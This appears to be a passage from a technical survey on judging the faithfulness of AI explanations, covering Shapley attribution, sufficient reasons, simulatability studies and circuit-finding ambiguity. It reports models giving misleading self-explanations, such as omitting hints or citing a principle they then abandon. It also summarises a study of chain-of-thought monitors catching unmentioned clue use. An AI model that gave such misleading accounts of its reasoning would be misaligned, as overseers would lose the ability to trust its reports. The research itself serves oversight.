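Suppose the answer requires pathway A and at least one of nine others. If the pathways turn on in a random order, A completes the answer unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 9/10. If instead each of the ten pathways were sufficient alone, each would have a Shapley value of only 1/10. Any cut-off low enough to include those sufficient pathways would also include A in the first case, where A alone is insufficient.

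Minimal sufficient sets distinguish the two cases: the first has nine pairs that all contain A, and the second has ten single pathways. The interaction between two pathways can also help. With a monotone yes-or-no value, it equals −1 only if each pathway gives the answer alone, because the only way to get −1 is 1 − 1 − 1. With a graded value, a negative interaction is weaker evidence. For example, if two pathways add 1.5 points each when alone and 2 points together, their interaction is −1, but neither is sufficient if the answer needs 1.8 points to win.

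### Credit for the wrong inputs

Shapley values can also give no credit to a member of a minimal sufficient set and some credit to something that belongs to no such set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed this for the inputs of simple classifiers. They call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing those inputs at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Their value function, which SHAP also uses, gives each set of inputs S the classifier's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary.

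They found their first counterexamples by searching through functions with up to four yes-or-no inputs. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that such functions also exist with arbitrarily many inputs. Two of the cases in that paper are these:

| Rule | Case | Relevant inputs | Shapley values, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output x₂ if x₃ is 1, and x₁ if x₃ is 0 | (1, 1, 1) gives 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
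| Output 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one other input is 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

Under the first rule, x₂ and x₃ together guarantee the output, so x₃ is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₃ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if x₂ is already fixed, but lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if x₁ is already fixed. These two effects cancel, and adding x₃ to any other set changes nothing.

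Under the second rule, the first three inputs guarantee an output of 0 whatever x₄ is, yet x₄ has the largest Shapley score of the four. A defender of Shapley values could reply that the score is positive because x₄ pushed towards an output of 1, which is impossible when x₄ is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that x₄ is never needed, either to keep the output or to change it. Both points are correct. The score measures how far x₄ shifts the average output, so a large score doesn't show that x₄ belongs to a sufficient set.

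It is less clear how often this happens. Of the about 4.3 billion possible functions of five inputs, the proof guarantees only that at least 14 have a relevant input that scores 0. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds "fairly loose" and leave the true frequency to later research.

### Changing the value function

Neither error can occur if the function is monotone and assigns 1 to sufficient sets and 0 to all others. Adding a player then never lowers the value, so no negative effects can cancel the positive ones. Every member of a minimal sufficient set gets some credit, because adding it to the rest of that set raises the value from 0 to 1. A player that belongs to no minimal sufficient set gets no credit, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. If it did, the resulting set would contain a minimal sufficient set that included that player.

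Huang and Marques-Silva later proposed this repair themselves, with Létoffé, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). The paper keeps the Shapley formula and attributes the problem to the value function. In its main example, a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. Both inputs are 1 in the case being explained, so x₁ alone guarantees the output.

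| Inputs fixed | Average output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the average output as the value, x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second, so its score is 0, while x₂ gets 1/4. With the yes-or-no value, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The yes-or-no value also improves the scores for the first rule in the earlier table, which become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. These match the beetle's numbers because x₂ needs either x₁ or x₃. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same value function and cites Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work on voting power as its inspiration.

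The repair makes the scores harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose average-output scores take only polynomial time. Their tool nuSHAP therefore samples orderings of the inputs and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), they compared its top-ranked inputs with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is true of the digits but not of the flowers.

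With the new value function, a score of zero is meaningful again for pathways, but other scores still can't prove that a pathway is sufficient. The examples with scores of 9/10 and 1/10 already used a yes-or-no value. Zeros may mislead again inside a network, where some components do harm in some combinations. Suppose A, B and C can each produce the answer alone. B and C together also produce it, as do all three, but A with only B or only C does not. A is sufficient, but its Shapley value is 0.

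### Citing the respectable reason

The main objection to the any-sufficient standard is that it lets an explanation give only the most respectable of a model's several sufficient reasons. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) describe a college admissions classifier that shows how serious this is. It admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male, and coming from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features, which the classifier should not use.

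Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Two combinations of these features are each sufficient for the classifier to admit her: grades and exam, or grades and hometown. An explanation that cites her grades and the exam is true and passes the standard, but it leaves out the evidence of bias. Heather and Nancy both have good grades and failed the exam, and they differ only in that Heather comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits Heather and rejects Nancy. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature, so the omitted reason for admitting Lisa, which includes her hometown, proves that this classifier is biased.

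Another of their theorems limits how misleading a single sufficient reason can be. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and they prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason includes a protected feature. Bob, for example, is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam, and any sufficient reason for admitting him must include his gender or his hometown. An explanation that gives one genuine sufficient reason therefore can't make a biased decision look unbiased, although it may not reveal that the model would make biased decisions about other people. Lisa's explanation is enough for her to know that her own admission did not depend on her hometown, but not enough for an auditor to judge whether the classifier is biased.

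The any-sufficient standard also does not excuse an explanation that leaves out a decisive hint in a hint test, because the inputs it cites are not sufficient to produce the answer.

This protection is weaker for pathways than for inputs. Lisa's hometown might have produced the decision through an active pathway while the exam pathway was a dormant backup. The loose version of the standard would still let the model cite the exam. The strict version would not, but if both pathways were active, it too would let the model leave out the hometown.

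### Saying "one of several"

A natural reply is that the explanation should indicate that other reasons exist. Darwiche and Hirth do this by reserving the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason. In their usage, the classifier admitted Lisa, but not "because" of her grades and the exam, since she had more than one sufficient reason. If she had come from a poor hometown, her grades and the exam would have been the only sufficient reason, and the classifier would have admitted her "because" of them.

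Checking whether an explanation should say "one of several" is fairly easy, as it takes only one ablation per member of the minimal sufficient set. If the value function is monotone, that set is the only one if and only if removing any one of its members loses the answer. For example, Lisa's admission is no longer guaranteed without her grades, but it still is without the exam, so there must be another sufficient reason.

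Listing all the reasons is much harder. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a single decision can have exponentially many. Darwiche and Hirth instead combine them into one formula, the complete reason. For Lisa, it is "good grades, and either the exam or a rich hometown". They can compute a compact version in time proportional to the size of the classifier, but only if the classifier is already in a suitable logical form, and language models are not in such a form.

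The reply makes explanations more honest, but "one of several" gives the reader very little information. Redundancy is common in language models, so the phrase would apply to many answers and readers would probably learn to ignore it. Lisa's auditor would know that another reason existed without knowing that it was her hometown. It would be more useful to decide in advance which features matter, such as the protected ones, and require explanations to include any sufficient reason that involves them. The auditor would then learn that Lisa's grades and exam were enough, and that her grades and hometown would have been enough too.

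## Judging explanations by the behaviour they predict

The auditor of the admissions classifier may only want to know whom it will admit next, not which pathways ran when it admitted Lisa. The behavioural standard is based on that interest. It counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, whether or not the explanation matches the model's mechanism.

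Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the strongest argument for this standard. They reason that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, and that knowing those criteria should help people predict the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, a model that screens job applicants states that it did not consider gender. An observer will then expect the same decision for an identical applicant of another gender. If the decision changes, the observer can tell that the explanation was misleading without looking inside the network.

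Explanations judged by the behaviour they predict are comparable to the feature-scoring methods LIME and SHAP, but words can describe combinations of factors that a list of separate weights would miss. A hint test works only on models that follow the hint, and Anthropic retired its version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after its models had begun to ignore the hints. A test based on prediction should keep working, because every useful model changes its answer when something relevant in the input changes.

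### From accuracy to a normalised gain

The test has four steps:

1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer. It might read a patient's description and predict heart disease.
2. The researchers choose a related input, called a counterfactual, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts what the first model will answer. It also makes a prediction with the explanation added.
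4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

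Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in prediction accuracy from an explanation, divided by the largest increase possible. It is 1 if the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes predictions worse. Normalising can change which model looks better. Explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by 7.5 points and those from Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.4, but their normalised gains were 26.8% and 28.4%, because the predictors had less room to improve on Opus. The score also becomes noisy as the accuracy without an explanation approaches 1.

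The choice of counterfactuals matters. Changing one factor at a time misses combinations of factors, and inserting random words produces questions that nobody would ask. Inputs that differ too much from the original test something else. Suppose a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer can't use this to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

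Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using real records. They took 1,000 pairs of records from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in traffic. Every question had two possible answers. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure. The main results are averages over five predictor models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

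### What the explanations were worth

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
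| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question, but most of the shortfall had another cause. A predictor that knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would score 91.0%, while the explanations reached only 34.9%.

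For 5–15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little strong, since the count includes pairs that the predictors might have got wrong anyway, but it clearly fits some cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Its explanation would have led almost anyone to predict that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

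The averages also combine very different results across subjects. The normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. So the explanations were least useful on the subject where a model might have most reason to hide its criteria.

An explanation might improve prediction just by being plausible, without drawing on anything the model knows about itself. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

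| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of her salary, position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had stayed longer, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right only when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting.

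Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though they add that a model could have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. It seems at least as important that explanations from outsiders with no access to the model's internals produced 88–95% of the gain. Part of that gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't occur. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one.

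### People and harder cases

In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations helped human readers much less than they helped model judges. The study used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and created related questions by methods such as replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". Explanations raised a weaker model judge's prediction accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. For 28 people predicting GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalised gain of about 5%.

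Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The models acting as judges first decided whether they could infer an answer, so an explanation could improve their score by prompting more guesses. The human sample was also small. But people's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified. Their notes show how this can happen. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail irrelevant to the model's next answer.

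Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present the most serious evidence against the positive case in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A useful explanation would have led a reader to expect this drop.

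Karvonen and colleagues tested five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and none predicted the effects of the edits better with the models' ordinary explanations than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the models on explanations backed by experiments. The new explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and made strong predictors worse.

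Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because classifying tidy records is unlike making odd mistakes on open-ended prompts. The studies also differ in that Karvonen and colleagues' predictors saw the model's whole response even without an explanation, so they had more information from the start. It seems that self-explanations can help on structured decisions with a few known features, but that this benefit does not yet extend to the surprising behaviour that people most want explained.

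### Informative enough for monitoring

People who monitor a model often need to notice certain kinds of reasoning rather than predict its answers to new questions. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning can be good enough for this even when it is incomplete. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad, not a narrative. If a model needs the scratchpad to do something complicated, traces of the work should appear there.

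METR researchers gave models mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

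With easy clues, the models often left the clue out of their reasoning. OpenAI's o3, used as a detector, saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It still caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even for the easiest clues, presumably because the reasoning reached the answer to a hard problem without really solving it.

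This is good evidence that an explanation can fail a threshold standard and still contain the information needed for monitoring. But if clue use were rare, at one run in 1,000, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

METR limits the argument to complex behaviour. A model that considers a protected characteristic when it reviews a résumé may not need to write about it, so its reasoning might not mention it. The admissions classifier's use of hometowns is that kind of behaviour. METR's test also concerns what the model did on a given input, not what it would do on others, so it supports judging explanations by their use more than it supports simulatability in particular.

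### Credit for sentences

Shapley values can divide credit under the behavioural standard too, but the players are now the statements in the explanation instead of the pathways in the network. The value of a set of sentences is the predictor's accuracy after reading only those sentences. Suppose an explanation has two sentences:

| What the predictor reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 |
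| Sentence 1 | 0.80 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.82 |

Sentence 1 adds 0.10 if the predictor reads it first and 0.08 if it reads it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.09. Sentence 2 adds 0.04 if read first and 0.02 if read second, so its value is 0.03. The two values sum to the whole gain of 0.12. Dividing by 0.30 gives a normalised gain of 0.40, of which sentence 1 contributes 0.30 and sentence 2 contributes 0.10. The interaction is 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the sentences give the predictor slightly overlapping information.

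These values are much easier to obtain than values for pathways, because they don't require ablating part of a network and a ten-sentence explanation has only 1,024 subsets of sentences. They can also show which part of an explanation has a problem. For example, GPT-5.2's sentence about not taking active measures would probably receive negative credit on the pair of dilemmas with the genders swapped.

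A sentence in an explanation gets credit for how much it improves the prediction, regardless of the size of the cause it describes. Suppose a model bases a diagnosis mainly on chest pain and slightly on the patient's region. Any predictor would already expect chest pain to matter, so a true sentence about it might get almost no credit. A sentence about the region could get much more because the region's influence is surprising. Ranking the sentences by credit would then place the region pathway above the chest pain pathway, even though it has less effect on the diagnosis.

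The boundary problem arises here too. If the explanation repeats sentence 1 word for word, and the repetition doesn't affect the predictor, each copy gets about 0.047 and sentence 2 falls from 0.03 to 0.027. The repetition adds no information, but a threshold of 0.05 would now exclude every sentence.

An average gain can also hide harm. A gain of 0.12 over 100 predictions could mean that the explanation corrected 12 and spoiled none, or that it corrected 30 and spoiled 18. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) score an explanation as actively helpful if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and as actively harmful if it does the reverse. Anyone reporting a normalised gain could easily report both counts too.

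### Different mechanisms, same answers

When two mechanisms produce the same output on every input that researchers test, no behavioural score can distinguish a description of one from a description of the other. For example, suppose a model can reach an answer from memory or by calculation, and both routes give the same answers to all the test questions. The explanations "I remembered it" and "I worked it out" may then be equally useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The sorting algorithms posed the same problem for Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption.

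The standard cannot score explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. A predictor that can add expects Haiku to answer similar sums correctly, so its predictions are right without any explanation, and the formula divides by zero. Neither Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 nor a true account of its two pathways improves those predictions. The two accounts could receive different scores only on sums that Haiku sometimes gets wrong.

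Defenders can reply that a difference in mechanism is harmless if it never affects behaviour. That seems right for most users, but finding no effect in a test does not show that there is never one. Suppose an explanation describes a model perfectly except that it omits a pathway which changes one answer in 1,000. If the predictor starts from an accuracy of 0.70, the explanation still scores about 0.997. Researchers can search for inputs that expose the omitted pathway, but a random sample of related inputs will contain few of them. Mayne and colleagues accept that their metric measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

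A rule can also predict a model's behaviour well without describing anything inside the model. The explanations borrowed from other model families come close to showing this, since they were written without knowledge of the model's internals. Hong and Roth state that explanations can improve prediction without being faithful to the internal process. Karvonen and colleagues go further and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of internal computation.

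Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none led to better predictions than reading the transcript. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour being predicted, but rarely connected them. For one tool, the descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

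One reply is to give up any claim about mechanism, as Karvonen and colleagues do. This is consistent, but the score then measures usefulness, and calling it faithfulness encourages people to infer more from it. A more ambitious reply is that knowing a model's real criteria is a good way to predict its behaviour, so a gain in prediction is at least some evidence that the explanation contains them. The best support for this is the part of the gain that outsiders couldn't match, but it is only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a related test, where they trained two models on the same data about one of them and the outsider predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

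### Whose predictions, and on which inputs

The same explanations can score quite differently depending on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the same explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after dividing each gain by the room for improvement, which gives 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. Gains also shrank steadily as the researchers let the related inputs differ in up to one, then three, then five features.

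A capable predictor may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. They chose test examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7. These predictors evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

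Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that did only this. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real explanation method they tested. They recommend including such a dummy as a baseline, using several predictors, and testing more of the model's errors, because general knowledge of the task helps less in predicting them.

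Hase and Potts selected their inputs with a similar aim. They kept only generated questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor had to rely on the model's reasoning. They also used the standard as a training signal. Training improved the detection of planted cues by about 35 points but improved prediction on general related questions by only 2, which suggests that a score on one kind of input may be a poor guide to the score on another.

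This standard depends on the choice of predictors and inputs, which can be defended on the grounds that every explanation is for somebody and about some range of cases. Shapley values for pathways also depend on choices, including the value function and what replaces an ablated component. Researchers can state which predictors and inputs they used, and the ranking of models appears to be more stable than the scores. When Mayne and colleagues left out each of the five predictors in turn, the resulting rankings had an agreement of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

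A high score from model judges is reassuring only to those who plan to use similar models as overseers. It is weak evidence that an explanation will help a human overseer, because in Hong and Roth's study a model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. If people are going to rely on the explanations, researchers need to test them on people, even though this is slower and more expensive.

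Some tests need no separate predictor. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then gave them the edited text to see whether the answer changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers first asked a model to identify the key evidence, its edits matched human judgements more closely but changed its answer less often, which made the explanations more plausible but less accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues regard a successful edit as useful evidence about behaviour, but not as direct access to the model's reasoning. Such an edit shows that the edited words affected the answer, but not which pathway carried their influence.

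## Whether internal measurements can single out the pathways

Only measurements inside the network can show which pathway carried an influence, and every standard except the behavioural one depends on them. If several incompatible accounts of the same run fit the measurements equally well, we have no single account to compare an explanation with.

### Two copies of one input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small case of this problem. A toy network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

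A = X, B = X, Y = A ∨ B

A researcher who doesn't know this wiring could propose any of four circuits: ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The ordinary test for circuit faithfulness sets everything outside the proposed circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. {A} passes because A alone carries the input to the output. {B} and {A, B} pass too, and only ∅ fails.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two alike can break the tie.

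Setting A or B separately solves the problem. Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets one component to 1. Each circuit predicts an output that is unaffected by changes to components it leaves out.

| | Input 1, nothing forced | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

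Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Forcing A to 1 gives it the value it would have had on the other input, which makes this an interchange intervention, where activity from one run is copied into another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same technique to separate three retrieval mechanisms. As long as some circuit fits perfectly, more experiments of this kind can only shrink the set of circuits that do.

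Even these experiments can't show whether both components were active. Suppose B copies the input only when A is 0, making B a dormant backup. Forcing A, B or both to any values gives the same outputs as in the original network. Each component also has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both networks, although the backup does nothing in a normal run. The researcher can tell the networks apart only by reading B's value when the input is 1. That value is 1 if B is an active copy and 0 if it is a backup.

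The example affects the standards differently. Under the dominant-pathway standard, A and B tie, but a researcher who ran only the ordinary test could credit A with everything while another credited B. The threshold standard requires an explanation to mention both copies, but the ordinary test can't establish that there are two. The any-sufficient standard is hardly affected, because the ordinary test checks for sufficiency and either copy is sufficient, though the standard's strict version also requires reading B's value. The wiring is irrelevant to the behavioural standard, because "the output repeats the input" predicts every normal run.

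### Many circuits in one small network

Trained networks can be much more ambiguous than this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in isolation, and 85 circuits gave the right output every time. They listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

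They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This kind of experiment had settled the two-copy example, but here it did not show which algorithm the network was using.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

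These counts probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a working circuit with one unused connection added presumably counts as another circuit. Two different algorithms that both match perfectly are a more serious conflict. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

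An analysis can also find structure that did not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that responded to emotion. In a similar test on the language model BERT, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activity distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. Comparing a result with randomised networks guards against this error, but it doesn't help to choose among circuits that all pass the comparison.

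### One model, one task, thousands of analyses

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already warned that a circuit's score depends on how researchers measure it. (This is not the Miller who surveyed the research on explanation.) They identified six choices in an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
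- what to put in place of the ablated activity
- which positions in the text to ablate
- whether to remove a signal or restore one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

One paper reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. It concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices change the resulting explanation. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write a different one. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the name-copying task, varied seven choices, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short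 statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one circuit-finding method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the size rule. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The table shows how far this rate fell when all analysts made the same choice on one point.

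| Choice | Options planned | Disagreement if all analysts choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement for ablated activity | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the circuit search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the analyses, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Under Mahale's most lenient rule, a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of the analyses agree on it. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

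The 73.2% figure overstates the disagreement among circuits that anyone would rely on. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small got the answer right only about half the time. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 connections or more produced the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time in the same comparison, so chance alone does not explain the agreement among the circuits the search found.

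Still, 27.1% is a high rate for a question as coarse as whether the behaviour lies in the early, middle or late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, since even two large circuits that were usually right agreed hardly more than chance would predict on which examples they got wrong. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate for a current model could be higher or lower.

A result like this is most damaging to the dominant-pathway standard, under which two analysts can't both be right if one places the main pathway in the early layers and the other places it in the late ones. Both circuits can be acceptable under the any-sufficient standard if each produces the answer alone, but many of Mahale's circuits did not.

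### Noising and denoising

One remedy is to combine noising and denoising. Noising replaces one component's activity in a normal run with its activity from a corrupted prompt, and denoising restores the component's normal activity in a corrupted run. Combining them helps because, as in the toy transformer, noising can miss the inputs of an OR and denoising can miss those of an AND.

Chen and colleagues use these blind spots to classify connections. A connection that only noising finds is part of an AND, one that only denoising finds is part of an OR, and one that both find is part of an ADDER. They tested combining noising and denoising on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search methods. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of connections, so the combined circuit included more of what mattered.

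Repeated searches also agreed more when they combined both kinds of experiment. On the name-copying task, two noising-only circuits of 5,000 connections from one search method differed, on average, in about 510 more places than two combined circuits did. The extra work is modest, since each search only has to run both kinds of experiment.

Combined circuits reproduced the model's output only about as well as noising-only ones, which Chen and colleagues say makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. The two-copy example predicts this result, because including the second copy doesn't improve a circuit's score on a test of whether it reproduces the output.

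The classification also depends on the two searches finding circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include some ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, and they support this assumption with a measure of misalignment.

Nested combinations are harder to identify. An example is the model that keeps its answer if A retrieves a fact, or if B and C each do half of a calculation. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, so noising one pathway at a time finds none of them. Restoring A brings back the answer, but restoring B or C alone does not, so denoising finds only A, and both experiments miss the calculation. A search that makes its removals permanent can find B or C, but which pathways it finds depends on the order of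 removal. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that each combination feeds the output directly.

### Removing the main pathway first

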